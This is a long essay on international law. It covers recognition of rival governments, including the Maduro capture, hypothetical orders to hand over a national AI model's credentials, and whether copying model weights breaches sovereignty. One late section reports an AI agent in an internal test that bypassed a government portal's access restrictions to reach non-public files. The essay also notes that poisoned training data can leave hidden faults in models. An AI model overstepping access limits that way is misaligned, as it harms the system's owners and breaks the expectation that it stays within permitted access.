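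Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had taken power in breach of the 1871 constitution. Taft replied that revolutions always break the old constitution, so by this argument no revolution could produce a new government. Costa Rica also noted that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognise Tinoco, though twenty other states had recognised him. Taft treated recognition as evidence of whether a government exists. A refusal is good evidence if it is based on a finding that the regime lacks control. The American refusal was based on how Tinoco had come to power, so it counted for less and could not outweigh the proof that he had governed.

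Britain nevertheless lost both claims. According to a case note in Probe International's *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases* (1988), the bank's transactions were out of the ordinary and "full of irregularities", so Costa Rica committed no international wrong by cancelling them. The claim over the oil concession failed because the concession violated Tinoco's own constitution. A ruler in control can therefore bind the state through ordinary government business, but not through every deal he makes. By analogy, a cloud company that gave a copy of a national model to a president who was preparing to leave could not safely assume that the state had agreed.

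The Tinoco case was easy in one respect, because Tinoco had no rival on Costa Rican soil. It also concerned money and oil, so Taft did not have to decide whether someone in Tinoco's position, or the president he had overthrown, could invite a foreign army.

### The Gambia and Yemen

Some lawyers think democratic title has since become more important, and The Gambia is their best example. In December 2016 the electoral commission announced that Adama Barrow had beaten President Yahya Jammeh. Jammeh conceded, then changed his mind and refused to leave office. On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for international help. Troops from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) entered The Gambia that day, and Jammeh left two days later.

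Other states treated Barrow as the president even though he controlled little more than the embassy, so effective control cannot have been their reason. He had an official election result that Jammeh had at first accepted, and the support of ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN Security Council. The Council backed ECOWAS's efforts to have the result respected, "by political means first", without expressly authorising force. If the troops entered lawfully, it was probably because Barrow consented.

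Yemen is weaker evidence. Houthi rebels took the capital in September 2014, and President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi resigned the following January. He then escaped to Aden and withdrew his resignation. Kritsiotis recounts in *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* that Hadi appealed to five Gulf states in March 2015 "to stand by the Yemeni people". A Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthis within days. The Security Council did not authorise the bombing, but in April it reaffirmed its support for Hadi's legitimacy.

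Hadi had won his only presidential election, in 2012, as the sole candidate, and his extended term had arguably run out, so his case hardly supports the view that a government's right to consent depends on democratic legitimacy. Other states seem to have assumed that an established president does not immediately lose the right to speak for his country when he loses the capital, especially while the fighting continues. The coalition also invoked self-defence, so it did not rely on Hadi's invitation alone.

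In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul, and Afghanistan's elected president, Ashraf Ghani, fled. No state claimed that he could still invite a foreign army, even though diplomats appointed by his government kept Afghanistan's seat at the UN. If being elected had replaced effective control as the test for who can consent, Ghani would have been in much the same position as Barrow.

The cases of The Gambia and Yemen support a narrower rule. A leader with little control may be able to invite foreign forces if the Security Council and the relevant regional organisations agree that he is the president. Chatham House describes similar limits on using force to restore democracy. Such force may be used after a coup or when a sitting government ignores an election result, and it generally needs a mandate from the Council or a credible regional body. A complaint that an election was unfair is not enough,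 because any state could then pick a losing candidate abroad, call the vote fraudulent and send troops.

### The gold at the Bank of England

The Bank of England held about $1.95 billion in gold for Venezuela's central bank, and Deutsche Bank owed the central bank another $120 million. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board to run the central bank, and the two boards sent conflicting instructions. The UK Supreme Court ruled on the dispute in *Maduro Board of the Central Bank of Venezuela v Guaidó Board* (2021).

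An English judge asked the Foreign Office whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and head of government. The Foreign Office quoted in reply a February 2019 statement that recognised Guaidó as "constitutional interim President". The Court of Appeal thought this left room for Britain to recognise Maduro as the person who in fact held power, since Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London.

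The Supreme Court disagreed. Under the *one voice principle*, British courts must accept the government's express statement about whom it recognises, because foreign relations are the government's responsibility. They may not look to the government's other dealings for a different answer. Recognising Guaidó as president meant that Britain did not recognise Maduro as president for any purpose, even though Guaidó's side accepted that Maduro had at least some effective control in Venezuela.

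Recognition also protected Guaidó's appointments. English courts generally will not question whether a foreign government's official acts inside its own territory comply with its own law. Delaware courts had already applied a similar rule to the board Guaidó appointed for PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. The appointment changed who controlled companies headquartered in Houston, but the Delaware judge held that it was still an official act that took place in Venezuela.

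Guaidó's board still did not get the gold. Venezuela's highest court had annulled his appointments. Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that, under the UK Supreme Court's decision, Maduro's board could rely on those rulings if they met English requirements for recognising foreign judgments. An English court would first have to consider whether the Venezuelan judges were independent, which Guaidó's board denied. In July 2022 a lower English court refused to recognise the rulings.

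Recognition can also end during litigation. Venezuela's opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government at the end of 2022, and Britain then recognised neither Guaidó nor Maduro. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, noted that this left the Commercial Court to decide how the case should continue.

The judgment settled only whom a British court must treat as Venezuela's president. The one voice principle divides responsibilities among British institutions and does not bind other states, so the judgment could not settle whether Guaidó could invite troops into Venezuela. Taft made the same distinction in 1923, when Costa Rica cited national courts that had followed their own governments on recognition. He agreed that those courts had been right to do so, but said their decisions had no bearing on the international question before him.

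### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro and his wife in Caracas and took them to New York for trial, reportedly using Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. By then the opposition's claim to the presidency had passed to Edmundo González, who by most outside accounts had beaten Maduro in the 2024 election. *The Law of Deposing Nicolás Maduro* (Anderson 2026) cites reports that the operation's attacks on military sites, ports and airports killed about 75 people.

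The US government did not claim that Venezuela had consented. Its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, called the raid a law enforcement operation and cited self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. He did not say what armed attack the United States was responding to. Anderson expected the government to reuse its argument for bombing alleged drug boats, which was that drug trafficking by a gang under Maduro's control amounted to an armed attack on the United States.

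The fullest official document is a memorandum of 23 December 2025 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that the department published a heavily redacted version on 13 January. The office advised that American law allowed the president to order the raid, and acknowledged that the operation would be an armed conflict under international law. It reached no definitive conclusion on whether international law allowed the raid.

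The memorandum does address who represented Venezuela, but only in an alternative argument. Opinio Juris' *A Truly Bizarre Invocation of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2026) quotes a passage that says the "true representative of the Venezuelan people" could not control the threat Maduro posed. The office was suggesting that the United States could act in self-defence because González, as the real government, was unable to stop Maduro, but it did not say that González had invited anyone to intervene.

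These two arguments require opposite answers about who governed Venezuela. In the drug-trafficking argument, the gang's acts count as Venezuela's because Maduro is the government, while in the memorandum's alternative he is a private threat whom the government cannot control. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but the United States would find it hard to present both as its view of who represented Venezuela.

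Kontorovich (2026), a commentator, argues in *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, that the United States did not need Maduro's consent. He reasons that a government's consent makes an intervention lawful, and that Washington did not regard Maduro as the government, so Maduro's objection was irrelevant to Washington. González had not opposed the raid, and afterwards he told Venezuelans that these were "decisive hours" and that his side was ready to rebuild the nation. Kontorovich thinks this could count as consent.

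Kontorovich anticipates the complaint that this lets the United States decide its own case. He replies that international law has no central authority to say who governs a country, so each state has to decide for itself. He admits that Russia abused this freedom when it used an invitation from Ukraine's ousted president, Viktor Yanukovych, to justify its intervention in Crimea. But he sees no such opportunism here, because the United States had refused to recognise Maduro long before it planned the raid. He credits the Biden administration with that policy, but it began earlier, in 2019, under Trump.

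The main reply is that consent must come from the government in effective control. Opinio Juris accepts that González won the election and calls Maduro a tyrant, but says there is no question that Maduro controlled the country. Anderson reports that most authorities would require consent from the government in control. The United States came close to this view after invading Panama in 1989. Its public case prominently cited the supposed consent of opposition leaders whom Manuel Noriega had kept from office, but the State Department's legal adviser said their consent would have been effective only if they had controlled territory and been able to govern.

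Even on the test of democratic title, Venezuela differed from The Gambia. Venezuela's electoral authority had declared Maduro the winner, and neither the Security Council nor the Organization of American States had given a mandate. It is also unclear whose consent the United States would have needed on its own view, because Kontorovich says it recognised González, while Anderson says it still formally recognised the National Assembly elected in 2015. González also made his statement after the raid, and in it he thanked nobody for help and set no terms.

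Kontorovich also argues, without relying on consent, that removing an illegitimate ruler kept in power partly by Cuban forces was not aimed at Venezuela's "political independence", which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects. But the article also protects territorial integrity, and American aircraft bombed Venezuelan territory. The Nicaragua case also weighs against his argument, because the International Court of Justice held that the way Nicaragua was governed did not justify the United States using force there.

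Even if the raid in Caracas was a law enforcement arrest, it needed Venezuela's consent, as Transnational Litigation Blog pointed out, so the question of who could give that consent remains.

Other governments' reactions mostly favour effective control. Chatham House reports that several members of the Security Council called the raid a breach of the Charter, as did the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 120 mostly developing countries. Britain and some others criticised Maduro's record but neither condemned nor justified the operation. That is poor evidence that they accepted Kontorovich's argument, since they had political reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

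The thin official explanation also makes the raid a weak precedent. *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code* (Duroy and Trenta, 2026) argues that even a bad legal argument gives other states something to rebut, while silence does not. If the United States had claimed an invitation from González, other governments could have asked to see it.

### Two governments order a company to hand over a model

Suppose Kenya has a national AI model that processes taxes and balances the electricity grid. A British cloud company runs it on servers in England. After an election, Kenya's electoral commission declares the challenger the winner, but the president refuses to leave office. He controls Nairobi, the ministries and most of the army, while the challenger has taken the oath in a town near the border. Each appoints a new head of the national AI agency, and each appointee orders the company to hand over the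 administrator passwords and keys that control the model.

If effective control is the test, the company should obey the president's appointee, at least if the president's control looks likely to last. If democratic title is the test, it should obey the challenger's appointee. Her claim would be weaker if the commission had declared the president the winner and she was alleging fraud, because the company would then have to judge the election itself. If recognition is the test, the answer varies by country. If Britain recognises the challenger and the United States recognises the president, the challenger could get the original in England while the president gets a backup copy in Virginia.

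The English courts would first look at whom the British government recognises as president. If it expressly recognised the challenger, they would have to treat her as president and would not normally examine whether her appointment of the agency's head complied with Kenyan law. But if the president's side produced a ruling from Kenya's supreme court annulling the appointment, the English judge would have to decide whether to recognise that ruling, as with the gold.

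If the British government said nothing, the court would have to find the facts itself. It would look to an earlier English case about money from a cargo of rice bought for Somalia. The judge asked whether the claimant was the constitutional government, how much stable administrative control it had, and what dealings Britain had with it. In a marginal case, he would also consider recognition by other states. He refused to release the money to Somalia's interim government, which did not control the whole capital. These factors draw on all three tests. A challenger who held one border town would probably lose unless her constitutional case was very strong.

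Two billion dollars in gold would have helped either Venezuelan board, but it would not have put Guaidó in charge of Caracas. Control of a model that collects taxes and runs the grid, however, might let the challenger govern, or let the president cut off the towns that support her. The company's choice could then create the control that a court would treat as decisive. A court applying that test should therefore look at who governed before the handover, and give no weight to power that either side gained from the model.

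### When to freeze access

The banks that received conflicting Venezuelan orders did not choose a side. The court appointed receivers, independent people who would hold the money, and Deutsche Bank paid them what it owed. The Bank of England made a *stakeholder application*, in which someone who holds property but does not claim it asks a court which claimant to obey. The cloud company could also make a stakeholder application, and would refuse to give either side the credentials or a copy of the weights until the court decided.

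The company should freeze control of the model but keep the service running. Venezuela's gold could sit in a vault during the case, although Maduro's board asked for an urgent hearing because of the pandemic. But if a tax system that relied on the model stopped for a month, nurses and teachers would go unpaid. A court could forbid new functions and appoint an independent engineer to install security fixes and keep existing functions running. Both sides could see a log of every change.

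A freeze is safest when both sides have an arguable claim and a handover would be hard to undo. A handover of weights usually is hard to undo, since the losing side might keep a copy. The case for a freeze is much weaker if one side already has access and is using the model to hunt its opponents. Freezing only new credentials would let that side continue, so the company should disable the dangerous function, with a court order if there is time to get one.

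A freeze also tends to favour whoever already governs. If the president can still collect taxes through the model while the case drags on, he has little reason to settle. Britain stopped recognising Guaidó more than three years after Deutsche Bank first went to court. The court should review the freeze regularly, perhaps every 30 days, and should consider whether the elected side is losing its chance to take office because of it.

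The English court's ruling on the credentials would decide who could give orders on a customer's account, but it would not authorise the use of foreign troops. If the challenger won and then asked the British army to seize a backup data centre in Nairobi, international law would still require Britain to show that the challenger could consent to this on Kenya's behalf.

### Recognition given to obtain an invitation

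Suppose Britain wants that data centre. On Monday it recognises the challenger, and on Tuesday she invites British troops to take it. Britain would have chosen the person whose permission it needed, so her consent would be little more than Britain's own decision. Any state could then avoid the rule against intervening in a civil war on the rebels' side by recognising a rebel leader as president the day before it invaded.

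Recognising someone too early can itself be wrongful, and Kritsiotis notes that it exposes a state to the charge of unlawful intervention even if it sends no troops. Britain would be treating the office as vacant while the president still held the capital. Its motive matters less than the facts it relied on. If the electoral commission, the African Union and the Security Council had all accepted the challenger's victory, Britain could recognise her for a selfish reason and still be right about who had won.

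Dates are often the best evidence. Yanukovych's letter asking Russia for help was dated 1 March 2014, after Russian forces had begun taking over Crimea and Ukraine's parliament had removed him. An invitation is more convincing if the leader made it before the troops moved and if other states had recognised that leader for other purposes. Britain's recognition of Guaidó would have looked odd as a basis for military action, because Britain kept its ambassador in Caracas and gave Guaidó's envoy no diplomatic status. Other governments could have taken those facts into account, even though an English court could ignore them.

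The wording of the request also matters. In May 2019 Guaidó's envoy in Washington wrote to US Southern Command welcoming "strategic and operational planning". Kritsiotis treats this as a formal request for assistance. It was public and came from someone many states recognised, so it was better evidence of a real request than González's remarks in 2026. But welcoming planning does not amount to agreeing to an attack, and the letter could hardly have justified a raid almost seven years later, when Guaidó no longer claimed the presidency.

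An invitation concerning a national AI system should identify the system and specify what the foreign state may do with it. A digital signature would show only that someone had the leader's key, and a video could be fake or made under duress. The leader would do better to confirm the request in person to diplomats from several countries, somewhere the intervening state does not control. Support from the elected legislature would help show that the leader was not acting alone.

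Later events can also show whether the invitation was real. If the challenger tells British troops to leave the data centre and they go, she probably had some authority over them. After Maduro's capture, the Trump administration chose to work with his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of González. That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that González's consent had made the operation lawful.

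## Whether entering a foreign network or copying model weights breaches sovereignty

British troops would need the consent of whoever speaks for Kenya to enter the backup data centre in Nairobi. If a British intelligence agency instead copied the model's weights over the internet from England, the African Union, to which Kenya belongs, would call this a breach of Kenya's sovereignty. The British government would say the copying broke international law only if it coerced Kenya or amounted to a use of force.

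UN members have agreed that international law applies to what states do online, and a remote operation that destroyed a power station would be unlawful under any of the main legal views. Governments disagree about intrusions that cause no physical damage, such as copying model weights.

### Any unauthorised access

The African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members in January 2024. According to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), the position declares unlawful "any unauthorized access by a State" to digital infrastructure on another state's territory. It also bars states from enforcing their law on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity there, even if the enforcement does no harm. The international law blog EJIL: Talk! quotes the position's description of respect for territorial sovereignty as "a primary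 rule". A victim state therefore does not have to prove coercion or force, because unauthorized entry is itself a violation. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) says the African Union expressly applies this rule to spying on data stored in the target's territory.

The rule is simple to apply, and it suits countries that suffer intrusions more often than they carry them out. But the figure of 55 somewhat overstates the agreement behind it. At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), held in July, Nigeria said on behalf of the African Group that each state remained free to express its own legal position. South Africa said that its position was still developing.

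Lawyers usually put France in the same group. In 2019 its armed forces ministry wrote that penetrating French systems without authorisation, or producing effects in France by digital means, "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty". The word "may" leaves France room to tolerate an intrusion. Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese professor of international law, reports in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that Austria extended the approach to industrial espionage in 2024. Kurosaki asks why the servers on which a company trains its AI should have less protection than a chip manufacturer's.

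### Certain effects

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, also treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, but whether it does depends on what the operation did. For operations conducted from abroad, the manual's experts looked for physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function such as collecting taxes. They disagreed about how much functionality a system has to lose, and about operations that alter or delete data without disabling anything.

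CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, a hypothetical case from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as expressly endorsing the manual's approach. Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the Czech Republic have followed it to some extent. Costa Rica named the same three effects in the July 2026 UN debate.

Schmitt directed the project that produced the manual, and Vihul was its managing editor. Their 2017 paper, *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, defends the existence of the rule by comparing cyber intrusions with other kinds of trespass. A Russian military aircraft that cuts a corner through Estonian airspace breaches Estonia's sovereignty even if it damages nothing and coerces nobody. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had breached Albania's sovereignty by sweeping for mines in Albanian waters.

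This comparison is also a problem for the view that an intrusion breaches sovereignty only if it has effects. If a harmless flight breaches sovereignty, a harmless intrusion into a computer arguably should too. The usual answer is that the aircraft is physically in Estonia, while the hacker is not. This difference is real, but it does not explain why it should be lawful to take a file through a cable and unlawful to take it on a drive.

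### The British and American positions

Since 2018 Britain has declined to accept that a separate sovereignty rule exists for cyber operations. It relies instead on the rule against intervention, which it interprets broadly. In a 2022 speech its attorney general suggested that a foreign state could break that rule by disrupting another country's hospitals, energy supplies or elections. In July 2026 the British delegate reminded the UN of Britain's detailed statements on intervention, countermeasures and force, but did not mention sovereignty. Kurosaki connects this position with the work of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, because a sovereignty rule could make many of the agency's intrusions unlawful.

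The American position is less definite and has changed over time. In 1999 the US Defense Department's lawyers thought other states might well come to regard an unauthorised intrusion as a violation of sovereignty. In January 2017 the department's general counsel issued a memorandum on the law of cyber operations, which circulated widely until the department restricted it to internal use. Gary Corn, the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, then argued publicly that sovereignty is only the principle behind the bans on force and coercive intervention.

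Corn and Taylor point out that states have made different rules for sea, air and space. Foreign ships may often sail through a country's coastal waters without permission, foreign aircraft need permission to fly over its land, and satellites pass overhead freely. They conclude that states still have to choose a rule for computer networks. Schmitt and Vihul reply that the freedom of ships and satellites comes from exceptions to territorial control, so the ordinary rule applies to networks unless states agree on an exception. Their reply is persuasive about physical entry, but it does not settle when a remote signal counts as entry.

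In 2020 another Pentagon general counsel, Paul Ney, said that he did not see enough state practice to conclude that international law generally prohibits such operations. Ney spoke only for the Defense Department. The US government's official 2021 statement says that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances" but does not commit the United States to a sovereignty rule, so an American lawyer could argue either side.

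States still disagreed after the debate in July 2026. A group of 33 states, including France, Norway and Ghana, put sovereignty and intervention first on a list of subjects that needed more discussion. Israel warned against calling any position settled law while views differed so widely. Over 100 states have now published positions, alone or through a regional body, so the remaining dispute is not simply due to states staying silent.

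### Four operations against a data centre

Suppose a foreign military unit, working from its own country, targets the American company's servers in Norway without Norway's consent. The foreign state has no claim of self-defence or other special justification. The table gives the likely results. It has no column for the United States because the US position does not produce clear answers.

| Operation | Any unauthorised access is a breach | Certain effects are required | No separate sovereignty rule |
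|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Breach | Usually no breach | Lawful unless part of coercion |
| Corrupting training data | Breach if the unit enters a protected system | Disputed until harm appears | Unlawful only if coercive or force |
| Remotely taking over a model | Breach | Breach if the loss of function is serious or government work suffers | Unlawful only if coercive or force |
| Shutting down the data centre | Breach | Breach if serious, but a brief outage is disputed | Unlawful only if coercive or force |

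*Copying the weights* leaves the company's service running. CCDCOE considered a similar case, in which a military unit copied more than 10 gigabytes of data from a foreign ministry. It found no interference with government functions, because the unit only copied the data and the ministry's services continued, and no coercion, because the purpose was to gather information. The result would probably change if an operator entered Norway to make the copy, since the manual treats physical presence differently.

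A later threat could also change the result. If the foreign state threatened to publish the weights unless Norway dropped its sanctions, it would be using the theft to coerce Norway. Copying the weights would not by itself be force, however valuable the model.

*Corrupting training data* can give a model a hidden fault that appears only in particular circumstances. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the data behind major AI models for as little as $60. Other research found that such faults can survive standard safety training. A defender of the effects test could say that the model was defective from the start, but Norway might be unable to prove this for years.

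A rule against unauthorised access solves only part of the problem. Kurosaki thinks it is enough because it applies at the moment of intrusion, but developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, so an attacker may be able to corrupt that data without entering the company's network. The African Union's wording would not clearly cover that case, though France's might, because it also mentions effects on French territory. Corrupting the data would become coercive if the foreign state used the resulting fault to extract a concession, and it could be force if the faulty model controlled machinery and killed people.

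*Taking over the model* can lock out its owner and stop its customers from using it. If Kenya's tax ministry depended on the model, Norway could complain about the loss of functionality on its territory, and Kenya could complain about the interference with its taxes. Kenya's claim would be less certain because the computers are in Norway. If the foreign unit used the model to issue its own tax demands, it would usurp a government function as well as interrupt one. Holding the model until Kenya changed its foreign policy would be coercive, and Britain could call it unlawful without relying on sovereignty.

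*Shutting down the data centre* produces the clearest effects. If the company had to replace damaged machines, the shutdown would meet the manual's test. If it could restart everything in ten minutes, lawyers would disagree about whether the test was met. Under Britain's approach, the answer would depend largely on what the servers did. Stopping an office assistant for an afternoon would probably not coerce Norway, but stopping a system that hospitals needed might.

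*Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) found that every state that had addressed when a cyber operation violates the ban on force looked at the operation's consequences. States widely agree that causing substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects counts as force. A shutdown that led to deaths in a hospital could therefore be force even though nobody fired a weapon. The threshold for less serious harm is unsettled.

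If the American company, as owner, gave US officials its passwords so that they could carry out a seizure order on the Norwegian servers, Norway could still object, because the company cannot waive Norway's sovereignty.

### Whether espionage is an exception

The traditional objection to a strict rule is that international law does not prohibit spying. States have long sent agents into one another's territory and punished the foreign agents they caught. On this view, an intrusion to copy weights is a crime under the target's law and a diplomatic embarrassment for the spy's government. It breaks international law only if the spy's methods do, for example by involving force.

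Schmitt and Vihul accept that states spy constantly, but they doubt that this makes spying legally permitted. A rule of customary law requires both a consistent practice and a belief that the law permits or requires it. Governments rarely claim a right to spy in another country, and usually deny the operation or say nothing. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that a state that breaks a rule and defends itself by appealing to exceptions tends to confirm the rule. Silence is harder to interpret, because a state may stay silent because it believes it broke the law or because it wants to protect its sources.

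Most of the manual's experts held that calling an operation espionage makes it neither lawful nor unlawful. A spy who disabled a hospital network to copy weights could therefore break international law by disabling the network. CCDCOE similarly finds no evidence of a general exception for espionage. The lack of an exception gives weights only limited protection, because under the view that a breach of sovereignty requires effects, copying usually breaks no rule.

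The value of what is stolen is another reason to treat AI differently. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the background records of more than 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, which denied involvement. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki argues that this attitude is harder to defend when weights are stolen, because weights are themselves a capability, while the personnel records were information about American capabilities.

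The distinction is useful but not entirely new. In the 1940s the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union design information for the American atomic bomb, and Britain imprisoned him for it. Soviet scientists still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb, whereas stolen weights are almost ready to use. Stealing weights is therefore more damaging, but the greater loss does not by itself turn lawful spying into a breach of sovereignty. States would have to accept that such theft is a breach, as Austria seems to have done for industrial espionage.

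### Kurosaki's paradox

Kurosaki's main argument is that states that keep foreign networks open to their own spies leave their own AI systems without legal protection. Britain has called its AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. The United States cited national security when it introduced its first export control on advanced model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. Yet if a foreign agency copied such weights from either country, Britain could not claim a breach of its sovereignty, and the United States would have no clear basis for claiming one.

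A state cannot take countermeasures unless there has been an earlier breach of international law. It can still expel diplomats, impose sanctions or prosecute the hackers. Its allies can do the same, but they would lack a shared finding that the theft broke international law. Kurosaki gives the example of a 2023 trial in Britain in which American, British and Australian forces retrained AI models while drones were in flight. If a foreign state copied the project's training data, the three allies might be unable to agree that the copying was a breach.

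He is right about this gap, but Britain loses less from it than his argument suggests. Britain thinks that entering a foreign server is not unlawful in itself, so it could enter the thief's server and delete the stolen copy without calling this a countermeasure, as long as it avoided coercion and force. The other government might regard this as a breach of its sovereignty, and Britain might miss another copy. But on Britain's view of the law, it would have options beyond sanctions, though it could not suspend a treaty obligation in response.

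Accepting the strict rule would also help the United States less than it might expect. If a thief copied an American company's weights from a data centre in Norway, the territorial breach would be against Norway. American companies run data centres in many countries, so the US government would often have to persuade another government to complain.

A rule against such intrusions would not necessarily prevent them. China has championed cyber sovereignty since 2015, and in July 2026 it added the principle of "digital sovereignty", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). Yet many governments regard it as one of the most active intruders into foreign networks. A rule can remain binding even if states secretly break it, but it protects model weights poorly because nobody can recall them once they are copied.

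One compromise is to treat an intrusion as a breach of sovereignty only if it causes more than trivial harm. Kurosaki attributes this idea to the lawyer Luke Chircop and suggests that a country's export controls on weights are evidence that losing them is serious. This approach would cover the theft of valuable models but not minor snooping. However, a state could control the export of nearly anything and then cite its own controls as proof of harm. A fairer test would be based on what the model can do and how much advantage the thief gained, though this might be hard to establish without examining the stolen copy.

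Kurosaki also thinks that customary law is moving towards the strict rule. The African Union's statement supports his view, and the growing value of AI gives other countries a reason to follow. But the support for an effects test, the British refusal and the American reservation make it too early to call the strict rule settled. Kurosaki does not say that the United States must adopt it. That choice depends on whether the country gains more from entering other countries' networks than it loses when they enter its own, and the growing value of its models increases the potential loss.

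### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016 US Cyber Command began Operation Glowing Symphony against the online propaganda of Islamic State, an armed group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. American operators entered the group's accounts, locked out its members and deleted material. Some of it was on commercial servers in countries where the United States was not fighting, including allies.

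The Washington Post reported in 2017 that American officials had argued about whether to notify the host countries before acting. The State Department, the CIA and the FBI favoured notice, partly because they depended on foreign governments' cooperation. Defence officials worried that a warning might leak and thought they could act without giving one. The government eventually notified some of the countries.

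Under the African Union's later position, the operation would have needed the host states' consent even though the accounts belonged to terrorists. Under an effects test, the answer is less clear, because the operators closed accounts and deleted files but did not necessarily disable the servers. Corn and Taylor's framework, which they wrote "applies equally" to terrorists' computers in another state, would allow the operation. The Pentagon's lawyers had been more cautious in 1999, when they warned that a host country could well object even to a precise attack on such equipment.

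The American debate is weak evidence for either side. Notifying a government is different from asking its permission, so the notices do not show that Washington thought it needed consent. Officials may have wanted only to avoid offending allies. A host government's silence also does not prove that it accepted the operation. As Brazil told the UN in July 2026, a failure to protest formally does not amount to acquiescence.

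Suppose Islamic State were running a stolen AI model on rented servers in Germany. The United States could enter the servers and delete the weights, or it could ask German police to seize them. The police might act more slowly, but they could also look for other copies and question whoever paid for the servers. It would be safest for the United States to ask first, unless it had good reason to think the group would learn of the request.

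### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI entered part of an Australian government website without permission. It was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first made ordinary requests to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent bypassed the restrictions. It reached non-public files, including internal file names and aggregate health statistics, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

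OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told Australia on 10 September through a public mailbox for reporting security problems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach and the delay. His government set up a taskforce to review its procedures and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. It also began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

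Australia directed these steps mainly at the company and at Australian law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian summary of Australian reporting, reports that government sources considered it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year and wanted developers to be accountable for what their autonomous agents do.

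The intrusion was not a US breach of sovereignty merely because OpenAI is an American company. The agent was working on the company's test, and there is no public evidence that the US government instructed, directed or controlled it. The African Union's strict rule would not change this, because it prohibits unauthorised access "by a State". Lawyers disagree about whether private parties can violate sovereignty on their own, but even if OpenAI could, the United States would not automatically be responsible. The *Australian Statement on International Law* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2026) said, two months before ministers disclosed the incident, that international law applies to "State conduct" in cyberspace.

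If an American intelligence agency had sent the same agent, whether it breached Australia's sovereignty would depend on which test applied. The intrusion would be a breach under the African Union's rule, and France's wording would support the same conclusion. Australia's claim would probably fail under an effects test, because the agent damaged nothing and Medicare kept working. It would also fail on Britain's view, because looking up statistics did not coerce anyone.

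Australia treated the incident as a company's failure, and ministers called the access unacceptable but its impact relatively minor. Australia therefore had little reason to accuse an ally of breaking international law, especially when the ally may have known nothing about the test. Its response is not evidence that it thinks states may freely enter its networks.

### What the home state owes

The United States might still have a duty of *due diligence*, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop its territory from being used to harm other states. In *Corfu Channel*, the court also held Albania responsible for the mines in its waters because it must have known about them and had failed to warn approaching ships, whether or not it had laid them.

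States disagree about how far this duty applies online. In 2015 a UN expert group said that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but it presented this as a voluntary norm. In the July 2026 debate, South Africa said that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must" take reasonable steps to address it. The European Union listed due diligence among the principles and rules of international law that apply online. Cuba replied, in effect, that cyberspace does not yet have binding rules on due diligence.

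The Medicare incident would be a weak case against the United States even if the duty is binding. There is no evidence that American officials knew about the intrusion while it was happening, and it was over by the time OpenAI found it in August. The *Tallinn Manual* would apply the duty only to operations with serious adverse consequences, and the harm here was small. Its experts also rejected a general obligation to monitor every network for misuse. The 2015 wording covers "internationally wrongful" acts, and an act by a private company may not be one.

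The duty also depends more on territory than on a company's nationality. If OpenAI had run the agent on servers in Norway, Australia should first ask Norway to stop it. The United States might share the duty if OpenAI's staff were directing the agent from California. If both the staff and the servers were outside the United States, a duty based only on OpenAI's American nationality would extend the existing rule.

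There are good reasons for such an extension when the home state can act more effectively than anyone else. Australia can block an agent's traffic, but the United States can order the developer to stop the whole test, and the directive to Anthropic showed how quickly such an order can work. A reasonable duty would require the United States to pass on warnings, investigate credible complaints and stop ongoing intrusions when it has the legal power to do so, but would not make it responsible for every mistake by an American agent.

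Suppose Australia told the United States that an OpenAI agent was still entering Australian hospital systems and provided records to prove it. American officials could no longer claim ignorance. If they let the test continue and patients missed treatment, Australia would have a much stronger due diligence claim than it had over the Medicare statistics. That claim would rest on the US government's decision to do nothing after the warning, because the intrusion itself would still be OpenAI's act.

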